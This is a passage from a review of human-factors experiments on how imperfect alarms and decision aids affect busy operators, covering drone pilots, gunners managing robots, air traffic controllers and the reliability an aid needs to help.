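In these simulations, a single pilot flew a drone from point to point, searched the ground through its camera and watched gauges that showed whether the aircraft's systems were working properly. An alarm sounded when it detected a gauge out of range. Watching the gauges was the aided task, and flying and searching were the concurrent tasks.

In their 2006 drone study, Dixon and Wickens compared alarms that were about 64% and 80% reliable with no alarm at all. Pilots did worse with the 64% alarms than without them. Dixon and colleagues explain that the gauges had green and red zones, so reading them took almost no thought. Pilots relied less on alarms that missed more failures. False alarms seemed to reduce both compliance and reliance, but the measures of the concurrent task were too insensitive to confirm the effect on reliance.

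Wickens and colleagues repeated part of this experiment in 2005 with 39 student pilots and an eye tracker. On each of nine legs, the pilot flew to a target, circled it and used the camera to answer a question about it, such as what weapons were on the south side of a building. On the way, the pilot looked for small camouflaged targets. Ten gauge failures occurred during the session. Each lasted 30 seconds, and the screen then flashed red if the pilot had missed it.

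One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The two weak alarms were both counted as 60% reliable. One caught nine of the ten failures and gave three false alarms, and the other caught seven and gave one false alarm. Pilots knew which kind of error to expect but not how often it would occur. In the table, the search scores come from quiet stretches of flight, and the gauge scores come from periods when the pilot was busy inspecting a target.

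| Measure | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflaged targets found | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Seconds to report a target | 6.1 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 10.1 |
| Gauge failures found | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Seconds to report a failure | 11.5 | 4.8 | 23.3 | 14.8 |

The alarms hardly affected how well pilots flew or reported on the main target. Wickens and colleagues concluded that pilots protected this task, which they saw as the most important, from the demands of the others. A study that measured only flying would have found that a 60% reliable alarm made little difference.

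A perfect alarm should free attention for the search. Pilots who had one spent 59% of their viewing time on the camera window, compared with 50% for pilots without an alarm, but they found no more camouflaged targets. Extra looking may have done little to reveal targets that small, or chance may have hidden a gain, since each group had at most ten pilots. Search performance fell from 89% to 61% with the miss-prone alarm, but the differences among the four groups were only marginally significant (p = 0.10), so this decline is plausible but not established.

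The loss on the gauges is much clearer, and bad advice alone can't explain it. Pilots found 42% of failures with the false-alarm-prone alarm and 58% with the miss-prone one. If they had simply obeyed the alarm, they would have found about 90% and 70%, assuming its errors fell evenly across quiet and busy periods. If they had ignored it, they should have found about 92%, like the pilots who had no alarm.

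Much of the harm from false alarms came from delay. Busy pilots with the false-alarm-prone alarm took an average of 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, almost as long as the 19 seconds that pilots without an alarm took after a failure began. Pilots with the perfect or miss-prone alarm looked within about 4 seconds. Pilots used to false alarms then spent about 7 seconds examining the gauges before they reported a failure. This total of 23 seconds left little of the 30 seconds available, so some of them probably ran out of time. With a longer deadline, the same alarm might have appeared to slow pilots down but do less harm.

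The looking times should be treated with some caution because pilots without an alarm took 19 seconds on average to look at the gauges but only 11.5 seconds to report a failure. This is impossible if both averages cover the same failures.

### Paying for misses and paying for false alarms

When an alarm misses events, people doubt its silence, which takes their attention from the concurrent task most of the time. False alarms make people doubt its alerts, which does harm mainly when the alarm sounds.

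The eye-tracking data partly fit this account. During quiet flight, pilots with the miss-prone alarm spent 46% of their viewing time on the camera window, and pilots with the false-alarm-prone alarm spent 56%. But the second group still spent 11% of their viewing time on the gauges, about as much as pilots without an alarm, although their alarm had signalled nearly every failure. Like the students in the joystick experiment, they seem to have distrusted the alarm when it was silent as well as when it went off.

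The joystick experiment was a stronger test because Dixon and colleagues exposed students to 32 errors of one kind, while the drone pilots encountered only a few of each kind. The gauge was also hard enough that checking an alert took mental effort as well as a glance.

When the miss-prone alarm correctly sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds. On the same trials, students with a perfect alarm took 0.41 seconds and students without an alarm took 0.91 seconds. The miss-prone alarm was therefore useful when it sounded, but it sounded on only 8 trials, and students had to watch the gauge on the other 72. With the false-alarm-prone alarm, students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real failure, nearly twice as long as students with no alarm.

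Students overruled nearly all of the misses but went along with 35% of the false alarms. Given these figures and how often students agreed with correct advice, those with the false-alarm-prone alarm judged about 82% of trials correctly, and those with the miss-prone alarm about 89%. Students without an alarm had a d′ of 3.03, which corresponds to about 94% correct for someone with no bias towards yes or no. Both groups with alarms did far better than the alarms themselves, which were right 60% of the time, but worse than students who had none.

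The miss-prone alarm also led students to report failures that hadn't happened. They did so on 18% of trials in which the gauge was in range and the alarm was correctly silent. People who expect a silent alarm to be wrong may become too quick to report a failure.

Students did well on this gauge without an alarm, which left little for any alarm to improve. Even the perfect alarm raised d′ only from 3.03 to 3.20, a difference that could be chance, though it did halve response times, from 0.82 to 0.42 seconds. Because accuracy on the aided task had little room to rise but could still fall, a 60% alarm had to have almost no drawbacks to be worth having.

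Dixon and colleagues suggest why false alarms might make people watch the gauge even when the alarm is silent. Sounds grab attention, and the alarm prone to false alarms sounded nine times as often as the one prone to misses. False alarms are also obvious at once, whereas an operator may not notice a miss until the trial is over, if at all. A person who keeps hearing false alarms may decide that the whole system is unreliable, without distinguishing false alarms from misses. Students may also have looked at the gauge in advance so that they could judge the next alert quickly. Their slow responses count against that idea, unless they looked ahead and then checked again.

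### Traffic alerts that worked better with more false alarms

Wickens and Colcombe found the opposite pattern with air traffic alerts. They tested two 75% reliable alerts in separate experiments with 12 student pilots each. Pilots whose alert's errors were mostly false alarms detected conflicts far better than those whose alert made equal numbers of false alarms and misses (d′ of 3.38 against 1.89). The first group also steered more accurately (an average error of 245 against 274).

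In the gauge experiments, a failure has a deadline, so a late response can turn a detection into a miss. Two aircraft on a converging course, however, become easier to judge as they get closer, so a pilot who waits sees better evidence. Wickens and Colcombe think this may explain part of the improvement in accuracy, although they can't explain all of it.

The false-alarm-prone version also had a larger share of correct alerts than the joystick experiment, with 42 of 58 (72%) compared with 40 of 72 (56%). Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to alarms for rare events, where most alerts may be false even if the system is quite good at telling conflicts from safe encounters. In the drone study, pilots responded too slowly even though 9 of the 12 alerts were real, so a high share of true alerts does not guarantee a fast enough response.

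Neither experiment had an unaided condition, so the break-even point is unknown, though the scores give a hint. The formula for the ideal user implies that a person who reaches a d′ of 3.38 with an alert whose own d′ is about 1.5 must have a d′ of at least 3 working alone. If pilots in the other experiment were equally able, they did much worse with the alert that had equal misses and false alarms than they would have done with no alert. This comparison assumes that both groups would have waited equally long for the traffic to develop, which may not be true.

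Wickens and Colcombe varied the load by making the steering stable or unstable. Unstable steering nearly doubled the average steering error, from 193 to 354 in one experiment and from 172 to 317 in the other. It had no overall effect on d′ for traffic conflicts, but it slowed pilots' responses to conflicts in the experiment with equal errors, though not in the other. The extra load therefore mainly affected steering, even though pilots were told to give steering slightly more weight. There was no unaided group, so the results can't show whether the alerts helped pilots keep their detection steady.

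The form of the alert mattered as well as its reliability. In the experiment with equal errors, pilots had a d′ of 2.14 with spoken alerts and 1.37 with a coloured border around the traffic display, and they steered equally well with both. Wickens's theory that seeing and hearing use separate resources would predict this. In the experiment with more false alarms, the spoken alerts brought only a marginal gain in detection and slightly worsened steering, perhaps because they interrupted it more often. Adding a middle alert level for uncertain cases generally did not help, and it sometimes made detection worse when steering was hard.

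### A gunner who also controls a robot

Experiments at the US Army Research Laboratory put people in the role of a tank gunner who also had to manage a robot. According to *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, an earlier simulation showed that adding the robot cut the gunner's detection of targets by about 30%. The laboratory then tested whether an aid could make up for this loss.

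Twenty students searched the area around the tank for ten hostile soldiers and ten civilians while supervising the robot or driving it by joystick. They also answered spoken questions, such as where the enemy was in relation to the robot. Vibrating pads on a belt, sometimes combined with icons on the screen, showed the direction of hostile soldiers. This version of the aid made no mistakes and did not react to civilians.

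The perfect aid helped students detect hostile soldiers, detect targets through the robot's camera while driving it, and answer the spoken questions. It also lowered their ratings of their own workload. The aid therefore freed attention that helped two concurrent tasks, as resource theories predict. But students found only 28% of the civilians with the aid, compared with 45% without it, apparently because they searched less for anything the belt didn't point to. An experiment that scored only hostile targets would have missed this harm and shown a clear benefit.

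Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, then tested two versions that were each 60% reliable with 24 new students. One version cued all ten hostile soldiers and gave eight false alarms. The other cued only two of the ten and gave no false alarms. Each student did the gunner's job under three loads: watching the robot's video, supervising the robot as it drove itself, and driving it. The table shows the share of targets the students found.

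| Robot task | Aid's errors | Hostile soldiers | Civilians | Targets seen through the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching its video | False alarms | 78% | 33% | 91% |
| Watching its video | Misses | 61% | 58% | 91% |
| Supervising it | False alarms | 55% | 44% | 64% |
| Supervising it | Misses | 53% | 47% | 74% |
| Driving it | False alarms | 64% | 32% | 77% |
| Driving it | Misses | 50% | 41% | 64% |

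Students detected hostile soldiers best when they only had to watch the video. On average, false alarms seemed to harm this detection less than misses did, but the difference between the false-alarm-prone and miss-prone aids was not significant. For targets seen through the robot, students did better with the miss-prone aid when they supervised the robot, though not significantly, and better with the false-alarm-prone aid when they drove it.

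These averages combine people who reacted in opposite ways. Chen and Terrence used a questionnaire to divide students by how well they thought they could control their attention. Those with low scores followed the alerts and did well with the false-alarm-prone aid, which cued every hostile soldier. With the miss-prone aid, they found fewer hostile soldiers as the robot task became more demanding, and the later analysis found a significant drop between watching the video and driving. That result comes from about seven people. Students with high scores responded less to the false-alarm-prone aid and found many soldiers that the miss-prone aid had missed. Two people doing the same work could therefore have different break-even points with the same aid.

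The 2008 experiment had no unaided condition. *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance* compares its scores with those that students in the earlier experiment got on the same simulators with a perfect aid. Students did better on hostile soldiers with the perfect aid than with the miss-prone one, and they were worse at answering spoken questions with either 60% aid than with the perfect one. The paper does not compare the 2008 scores with the earlier experiment's unaided scores, which could have shown whether a 60% aid was better than none.

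Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011), in *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, extended the work to a team of four ground robots coordinated by RoboLeader, a software assistant that recommended changes to their routes. RoboLeader was 60% or 90% reliable, and its errors were mostly false alarms or mostly misses. The kind of error affected performance on tasks that needed visual scanning, such as finding targets and editing routes. People with better spatial ability did better on those two tasks. Two levels of reliability are enough to estimate a linear trend, but the reported comparisons are only among imperfect versions of RoboLeader. Without an unaided baseline, they don't show how reliable RoboLeader must be to improve performance.

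### Adding and removing the second task

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that people failed to notice an automated monitor's errors when they had several tasks at once, but not when monitoring was their only task. Researchers call this complacency, meaning that people stop checking a system that usually works. The result is good evidence that a second task makes an aid's mistakes harder to catch, but it doesn't show whether a busy person does worse with the aid than without it.

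A little algebra shows how complacency could move the break-even point. Suppose that the aid catches a share s of failures, and that the user acts on every alert and catches a share c of the failures that the aid misses. Then

share of failures found = s + (1 − s) × c

If she would find a share h without the aid, she breaks even when

s = (h − c) ÷ (1 − c)

Here s is the aid's hit rate, not its reliability, and the formula assumes false alarms do no harm. Suppose an operator with nothing else to do finds 95% of failures alone and catches 90% of the aid's misses. The aid then breaks even if it catches 50% of failures. When she is busy, she finds 85% alone, and the break-even hit rate depends on how much worse she gets at catching the aid's misses.

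| Situation | Found without the aid | Share of aid's misses she catches | Hit rate the aid needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else to do | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| Busy, checks almost as well | 85% | 80% | 25% |
| Busy, checks somewhat less | 85% | 70% | 50% |
| Busy, hardly checks | 85% | 20% | 81% |

A heavier workload lowers the reliability an aid needs if people keep checking for failures themselves, and raises it if they stop. People who stopped checking entirely would need an aid that caught as many failures as they would have found alone. The false-alarm-prone drone alarm did harm because pilots did not act promptly on its alerts, an effect this model leaves out.

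In one experiment, 48 people watched video from a ground robot and searched for insurgents. An aid marked people on a map as insurgents or not, and was right 93%, 75% or 55% of the time, depending on the participant's group. All participants did the search as their only task in one session. In another, they also had to listen for their radio call sign and press the coloured, numbered button named in the message.

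Neither the aid's reliability nor the second task significantly affected search performance, alone or in combination. People agreed with the 55% aid more often when they had the radio task, on 8.5 of about 15 judgements compared with 7.4 without it. This would normally be expected to reduce accuracy, but no reduction was found. The radio task added little work, raising average workload on a standard questionnaire from 26 to 29 points. Since scores were not significantly better with the 93% aid than with the 55% aid, the performance measure was probably too coarse to show how either compares with working unaided, and there was no unaided condition to compare them with.

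A newer experiment did include a fully manual condition. Forty-five people steered a cursor, monitored gauges, managed fuel pumps and answered radio calls in an open-source simulator modelled on a NASA test battery. The software took over these jobs at five levels, from none of them to all of them. Only the automatic steering failed, and it was 50%, 70% or 99% reliable, depending on the group. Steering improved with higher reliability and with more automation, and the effect of automation level did not differ detectably between the reliability groups.

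This is only limited evidence that even half-reliable automation can help people who have several tasks. A visual signal alerted people whenever the automatic steering had failed, so they did not have to check it, and checking is the main burden of using weak alarms. The automation also did the steering rather than advising on it, so it was not a decision aid. The result does support the idea that the break-even point would drop if an aid could flag its own errors, which real diagnostic aids generally can't do.

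The table shows which of the experiments had a comparison without an aid and which varied the other work.

| Experiment | Reliability of the aid | Unaided baseline | Other work varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wickens and colleagues, drone with gauge alarm | 60%, 100% | Yes | Yes, quiet and busy periods |
| Dixon and colleagues, joystick and gauge | 60%, 100% | Yes | No |
| Wickens and Colcombe, traffic alerts | 75% | No | Yes, easy and hard steering |
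| Gunner with perfect cues | 100% | Yes | Yes, two robot tasks |
| Chen and Terrence, gunner with weak cues | 60% | No | Yes, three robot tasks |
| Search with a ground robot | 55%, 75%, 93% | No | Yes, with and without radio task |
| Task battery with automatic steering | 50%, 70%, 99% | Yes | Not separately from the automation |

Only the 2005 drone study tested weak decision aids against an unaided baseline at two levels of workload. High workload lowered the detection of gauge failures by 8 percentage points without an alarm, and by 42 and 58 points with the weak alarms. This pattern would be expected if the break-even point rises with workload. However, detection scores were all 100% in quiet periods, so accuracy could not have shown any benefit from the alarms there.

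These experiments all used fairly short sessions. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, studied people supervising several unmanned aircraft. Accuracy on the more demanding surveillance task fell over time, especially when the automation's reliability was low, and people depended less on the automation as the session went on. A weak aid that was worth having in the first half hour might not be worth having later if unaided accuracy fell more slowly, but its value might not change if unaided accuracy fell just as fast. Wohleber et al. also noted that fatigue can set in even when the workload is low, so conditions other than added work can change how useful an aid is.

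### A weak aid that helped

The best evidence that weak aids can help busy people comes from the Illinois group itself. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, used a similar drone simulator, but here the aid searched the camera image for military targets at the same time as the pilot. This detection task was very difficult. Pilots also had a concurrent task, and the experimenters varied which task had priority. An aid that was only 60% reliable improved human performance.

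The most likely reason this result differs from the gauge experiments is the difficulty of the aided task. Busy pilots found 92% of gauge failures without an alarm, so a 60% reliable alarm could do little except help them find failures faster. When a search is so hard that unaided accuracy falls below 60%, pilots would gain even by simply following such an aid on some cases.

The other work may also have been lighter than in the earlier simulations. In a 2005 report, Dixon and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment, and the pilots in it had a perfectly reliable alarm for the gauges. That removed much of the monitoring that kept the earlier pilots busy. So the experiment is evidence that a 60% reliable aid can help someone who has other work to do, but not that it helps under the load that produced the losses on the gauges.

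The value of a gain also depends on which task improved. According to Dixon and colleagues, false alarms in the 2005 version disrupted the concurrent task at least as much as misses did. A pilot might find more targets with the aid but do the rest of the job worse, which could be worthwhile in a search mission but not when the pilot is also keeping an aircraft in the air.

Priorities affected the results, especially with the miss-prone aid. This may be because misses leave the user to do much of the searching, so success depends on how much attention she chooses to give it, whereas alerts direct her attention whatever she has decided to prioritise. Performance got worse when the experimenters directed attention to the false-alarm-prone aid. Telling people to concentrate on an aided task does not necessarily bring them closer to the ideal use of the aid, and it may make them waste more time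 on false alerts.

De Visser and Parasuraman reached a more optimistic conclusion in 2011, from simulated reconnaissance missions with air and ground robots. People working with an imperfect aid did better than either the people or the aid alone, and the aid also helped on high-load missions. Here too the aid had to recognise targets, which is harder than seeing whether a needle has left a green zone.

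Neither of these results shows that people benefited because they were busy, since a person doing only a very hard search would probably also gain from an aid that is 60% reliable. To test whether the extra work mattered, an experimenter would have to remove the concurrent task and see whether the gain shrank.

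## Whether people lean on an aid more when the task is hard or time is short

The drone pilots who gained from a 60% reliable aid in a very hard search must have relied on it at least some of the time. How much people rely on an aid is a separate question from how well they perform with it, because relying on it raises accuracy only where the aid is right more often than its user. When the aid is less accurate than its user, following it more often usually makes performance worse.

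Researchers usually measure dependence as the share of cases in which a person's answer matches the aid's advice. This measure is flawed when difficulty varies, because agreement tends to fall as cases get harder even if the person ignores the advice. A person who never looks at the advice will still match it on about 90% of easy cases if she and the aid are each right on 95% of them. If each is right on only 65% of hard cases, they will match on about 55%.

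### An aid that erred more on harder problems

Difficulty could make people depend on an aid more or less. A person who finds a judgement hard may leave it to the aid, but aids also make more mistakes on hard cases, and someone who notices the mistakes may stop trusting the advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports an experiment that tested these two effects against each other. In an online simulation, 56 students steered a ship that was about to collide with another. An aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the student had eight seconds to choose. The choice was hard when going left and going right would leave the ships almost equally far apart.

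The experimenters made the aid err more often on harder turns, because a real collision-avoidance program would probably err most when the two options hardly differed. They also gave the aid a confidence figure that fell as the turns got harder, and showed this figure to half the students.

| Difficulty of the turn | Times the aid was right | Confidence figure | Students followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
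| Easy | 9 of 9 | 75–80% | 80.6% |
| Moderate | 8 of 11 | 70–74% | 73.4% |
| Hard | 7 of 12 | 65–69% | 64.3% |

Students followed the aid less on hard turns, though the experimenters had expected them to follow it more. The confidence figure can't be the reason, because students who saw it followed 75% of the advice and students who didn't followed 72%, a difference that could easily be chance. The figure was also too low on easy turns, where the aid never erred, and too high on hard ones.

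The experimenters attribute the drop to trust. Students got a score after every turn, so they could learn that the aid failed on hard turns. This explanation is an inference, because students rated their trust only once, at the end, and the experimenters did not measure whether it was lower on hard turns.

The flaw in the agreement measure could also explain these results. Suppose a student working alone chooses the better turn on 75% of easy trials and 55% of hard ones. If she follows the aid on 22% of easy trials and 27% of hard ones, and decides alone on the rest, she will match its advice on 80.6% and 64.3% of them, as the students did. Her agreement with the aid falls by 16 points even though she leans on it slightly more when the turn is hard. The experiment had no unaided condition, so the students' own accuracy is unknown and their results fit either explanation.

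It is also unclear whether following the aid less on hard turns would have been a mistake. With only two directions to choose from, advice that is right 7 times in 12 is little better than a coin toss. Students who followed more advice kept the ships further apart (the correlation was 0.59 when they saw the confidence figure and 0.48 when they did not), so the aid seems to have been useful overall. But students who rejected wrong advice passed much closer to the other ship than those who accepted it, about 21 pixels away compared with 57. Perhaps this is because the aid's definition of the best turn also counted efficiency and the rules of navigation.

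### Mistakes on easy cases and the label "difficult"

In two target-detection experiments, some people had an aid that erred only on difficult trials, while others had one that erred only on easy trials or on both. People who saw the aid fail on easy trials mistrusted it and disagreed with it more on the difficult ones. They were also more willing to report a target on weak evidence, and they performed worse overall. Whether the errors were misses or false alarms made little difference. The agreement measure is less of a problem here than in the ship experiment because the comparison is between people facing difficult trials with different aids.

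Lehner and colleagues' argument about shared errors implies that, in principle, an aid does most good if it errs on cases its user finds easy. But a user who sees an aid miss something obvious may conclude that it can't be trusted with anything harder, and then ignore it where she needs it most. Telling users what the aid is bad at might help them avoid that conclusion.

Believing that a case is hard can be enough to make people depend more on an aid. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, describes an experiment in which Schwark and colleagues (2010) told people that some trials would be difficult, whatever their real difficulty. People agreed with the automated aid more often on those trials. The label didn't change the evidence or the aid, so the extra agreement can't have come from people's own judgments happening to match the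 aid's more often. It would have improved accuracy only if the aid was better than the person on those trials, which were often not hard. Schwark and colleagues did not check whether the label changed how difficult the trials seemed.

Patton tried to change people's sense of difficulty without a label. Participants had to find a hostile ship among 15 others after a block of trials with either 2 ships or 28. Patton expected 15 ships to seem harder after 2 than after 28, but the two groups gave nearly the same difficulty ratings (3.97 and 4.15 out of 5). The difference in how often they used the aid could have been due to chance. Since the manipulation failed, the experiment neither supports nor contradicts the labelling result.

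### Trust and self-confidence

According to Patton, studies of aids that are always present mostly find that people depend on them more when the task is harder, while the few older studies of aids that people can switch on or off found that difficulty made no difference. In those older studies, by Lee and Moray (1992) and by Riley in the mid-1990s, people tended to use automation when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in doing the task themselves.

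If that account is right, difficulty should increase use only when it lowers people's confidence in themselves more than it lowers their trust in the aid. Patton tested this in three experiments. In one, about 150 students watched trucks fill with packages and dispatched each truck when it was full, while also matching package codes. They could switch on an alert that was 86% reliable at telling them when a truck was full. When the codes were harder to tell apart, students matched 81% of them correctly instead of 93% and dispatched 57% of trucks on time instead of 63%. But neither their confidence in dispatching trucks by hand nor their use of the alert changed much.

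So the students were doing worse and didn't react to it. *Perceptions of Difficulty in an Automation-Supported Task* (2025), a conference paper, raises the possibility that people often choose poorly when to use automation because they misjudge the task's difficulty. The truck experiment only partly fits that idea, because students rated the harder version as more work but didn't take this as a sign that they needed help.

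The ship-detection experiment with 2, 15 and 28 other ships made the difference in difficulty much larger, and this time use of the aid rose.

| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile ship and its behaviour correctly identified | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Difficulty rating without the aid (out of 5) | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Trust in the aid minus self-confidence | −0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
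| Switched the aid on | 45% | 78% | 83% |

The gap between trust and self-confidence widened mainly because self-confidence fell from 3.3 with 2 ships to about 2.2 with 28, while trust rose only from 3.2 to 3.5. Most of the change in both self-confidence and use of the aid came between 2 and 15 ships.

Patton's analysis of individual choices found that self-confidence and the number of ships each predicted use of the aid, but ratings of difficulty and workload didn't. This is hard to reconcile with the dissertation's abstract, which says that perceived workload influenced use. Average ratings at the three levels of difficulty moved together with use, but people who rated the task harder than others did were no more likely to switch the aid on. The gap between trust and self-confidence correlated with use at 0.32, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in use.

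An earlier version of the same task shows that using an aid more can be sensible even when the aid gets worse. As in the collision experiment, the aid became less reliable as the task got harder. It highlighted the hostile ship on 89% of trials with 5 other ships and on 62% with 20. But here people did so badly alone that they still had a lot to gain from the aid. They identified both the hostile ship and its behaviour on only 26% of trials without it and on 43% with it. They switched it on slightly more often with 20 ships (63% against 52%), although the trend over all four levels of difficulty could have been chance.

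However, the people who most needed the aid did not use it more. Patton found no correlation between people's accuracy without the aid and how often they switched it on (0.007), as Riley had found. People may have only a rough idea of their own accuracy. In the experiment with up to 28 ships, self-confidence correlated with performance at 0.34.

### Workload and time pressure

A concurrent task gives people another reason to lean on an aid, since checking the aid takes time they could spend on the other task. The effect of workload seems to depend on age. McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011) found that workload affected how much younger adults complied with an aid and how well they performed, but it had no such effect on older adults. Patton cites this study as evidence that dependence rises with demand, but that seems to be true only of the younger group. An experiment on students may therefore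 overstate how much a busy older operator would change her use of an aid.

Patton also looked for studies that varied workload and measured both trust and dependence, and found three usable ones with conflicting results. In a study by Chien and colleagues, people under higher load trusted and complied with the automation more, but relied on it most when load was low. A single measure of dependence would have hidden this difference between compliance and reliance.

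Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied 17 active-duty US Army aviators doing four simulated flight tasks at once. The aviators could choose to have software take over any of the tasks, which is the same choice of whether to use help that a decision aid presents, though the software was not a decision aid. They could switch it on themselves or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped. The software was 70% reliable in two of the four five-minute trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

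The aviators used the software about as much at 70% as at 90%. Neither their general trust in automation, measured by questionnaire at the start, nor their trust in this software, measured the same way after every trial, predicted how much they used it. Workload did predict whether they accepted a prompt. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they accepted one and 15.9 when they didn't. Greater use of the software was associated with better scores but not with lower workload ratings, perhaps because the aviators monitored it.

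This is good evidence that a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for watching what people do. It fits Patton's review of earlier studies, in which the correlation between trust and dependence averaged only 0.15. It is weaker evidence that reliability doesn't matter, because a study of seventeen people can detect only large effects. Ranes and colleagues also created the two levels of reliability partly by changing how quickly the software responded, which may be harder to notice than a mistake. They suggest that the aviators considered both levels good enough. Someone who treats aids that are 70% and 90% reliable alike could be right to use both, but would gain much less from the weaker one.

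Time pressure matters most when checking is slow. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang gave 41 students 100 trials of 10 seconds each, in which they tracked a moving circle and looked for a person in four photographs. They could see only one display at a time, and switching took half a second. An 80% reliable aid told them whether the photographs contained a person. The table shows how often students followed the aid without checking the photographs.

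| | Trials 1–25 | Trials 76–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on an alert without checking | 29% | 54% |
| Took no action during a silence without checking | 44% | 65% |
| Average tracking score | 156 | 202 |
| Average detection score | 102 | 99 |

As the students learned to depend more on the aid, they had more time for tracking, and their detection score hardly changed. The scoring helps explain why. Following the aid on every trial would have earned at most 5 points on each of the 80 trials where it was right, or about 100 points per 25 trials, which is what they were already scoring. Checking the aid therefore earned them few extra points on the detection task and took time from tracking. Some of the improvement in tracking was probably practice.

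Most students fell into two groups that the averages hide. By the last 25 trials, 16 of the 41 acted on more than 90% of alerts without checking, and 15 did so on fewer than 10%. Schuler and Yang say that most people end up either following or discarding the aid, but students who rarely acted without checking may have been checking every alert rather than ignoring the aid. Dependence grew with experience under time pressure, but everyone had the same time limit, so the experiment doesn't show that the pressure caused the growth.

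Rieger and Manzey (2022) varied time pressure directly in a visual search task that people did with or without an aid. The aid partly offset the harm from time pressure, but people using it still did worse than the aid would have done alone, as Bartlett and McCarley's participants did with a 93% reliable aid. People may therefore rely too little on a good aid even under time pressure.

### How dependence changes the break-even point

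In the model of a user who follows the aid on a share p of cases, a rise in p leaves the break-even point where it was, but only if she follows the aid equally often on every kind of case. When dependence varies with difficulty, the break-even point over all cases does move. If easy and hard cases are equally common and the aid is equally reliable on both,

break-even reliability = (p on easy cases × h on easy cases + p on hard cases × h on hard cases) ÷ (p on easy cases + p on hard cases)

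where h is her unaided accuracy. This is an average of her accuracy on the two kinds of case, weighted by how often she follows the aid on each. The table uses the earlier figures of 95% on easy cases and 65% on hard ones.

| Follows the aid on | Break-even reliability | Change in accuracy with a 75% aid |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of easy and 40% of hard cases | 80% | −2 points |
| 20% of easy and 60% of hard cases | 72.5% | +1 point |
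| 60% of easy and 20% of hard cases | 87.5% | −5 points |

All three users follow the aid on 40% of cases overall, but an aid that is right 75% of the time helps one of them and harms the others. The students who sorted shapes behaved as if they followed advice about twice as often on hard shapes as on easy ones. With that ratio, the break-even reliability in this example would be 75%. If people instead abandon an aid on hard cases because they have seen it make a silly mistake, the break-even reliability rises towards their own accuracy on easy cases.

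The same weighting applies across people. If the people who are worst at the task followed the aid most, a group's break-even reliability would be lower than its average unaided accuracy. Patton found no such link, so the break-even point would equal that average.

A second task can both lower h and raise p. Suppose being busy lowers her accuracy on hard cases from 65% to 60%, and raises the share on which she follows an aid that is 55% accurate from 20% to 80%. The aid is then closer to break-even, at 5 points below her own accuracy instead of 10. But it now lowers her accuracy by 4 points instead of 2, because she follows it four times as often. People who stop noticing an aid's errors when they have several tasks are near the extreme of this pattern, where p is close to 1.

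Relying on the aid more in hard cases is also less useful if the aid is less accurate on them. If the 75% aid is right on only 60% of hard cases, a user who follows it on 60% of them instead of 20% loses 3 points of accuracy on those cases instead of 1.

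## Evidence from air traffic control, mammography and baggage screening

Most participants in the experiments on difficulty and workload were students doing tasks they had just learned. Professionals make fewer mistakes without help, which should raise the break-even point. They may also know better which cases need a second look, which should lower it if they rely on an aid only for those cases. Experiments with air traffic controllers and radiologists give some idea of how these effects balance.

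### Controllers with imperfect conflict alerts

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, and a conflict is a pair of aircraft on course to come closer than that. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a conflict-detection aid in a simulation of a future system in which pilots and controllers share decisions. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had less mental workload. In a second experiment the aid made errors, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it. That one conflict is too little evidence to work out how reliable the aid would have to be for its benefits to outweigh its harm.

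In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) found that controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than without one. When the aid was imperfect, their performance on the main task got significantly worse, and they felt more confident about working without it. They did slightly worse with an aid prone to misses than with one prone to false alarms, though the difference was marginal.

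The two researchers published a journal article on controllers in 2010, and Rein and colleagues list its results for certified controllers who also had other tasks. A 67% reliable aid caught two-thirds of the conflicts and gave no false alarms, and controllers did almost as well with it as without it (d = 0.07). A 75% reliable aid caught every conflict, but a quarter of its alerts were false. Controllers did significantly better with it than without it (d = 0.49). If this is the same work as the 2007 paper, controllers did worse with the imperfect aids than with a perfect one, but no worse than with no aid.

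These figures put the controllers' break-even point at about 67%, well below the 80% or so that the drone simulation suggested for people with several tasks. But the two aids differed in both reliability and the kind of error they made. The 75% aid may have helped more because it never missed a conflict, in which case a 67% aid whose only errors were false alarms might have helped too. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, pilots did better with traffic alerts that erred towards false alarms.

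The best evidence that directly compares light and heavy workload comes from novices doing a job related to air traffic control. In *Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017), 16 volunteers at a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) research centre rerouted aircraft around severe weather, using a tool that recommended one or more routes and had either low or high reliability. They also had to monitor the airspace and deal with messages, and the experimenters varied the amount of this extra work.

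The tool's reliability made little difference when the volunteers had little other work, because they had time to compare routes themselves. When they were busy, a poor tool hurt their performance. Wickens and Dixon also found that performance depended more on reliability under high workload, which can happen without any change in the break-even point.

Half of the volunteers had extra training on how the tool arrived at its recommendations and when to trust them. They did better than the others only when they used the tool while busy. A busy person who knows where an aid tends to fail can focus her checking on those cases, so training may lower the reliability an aid needs when workload is high.

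### The FAA's attempt to borrow a threshold

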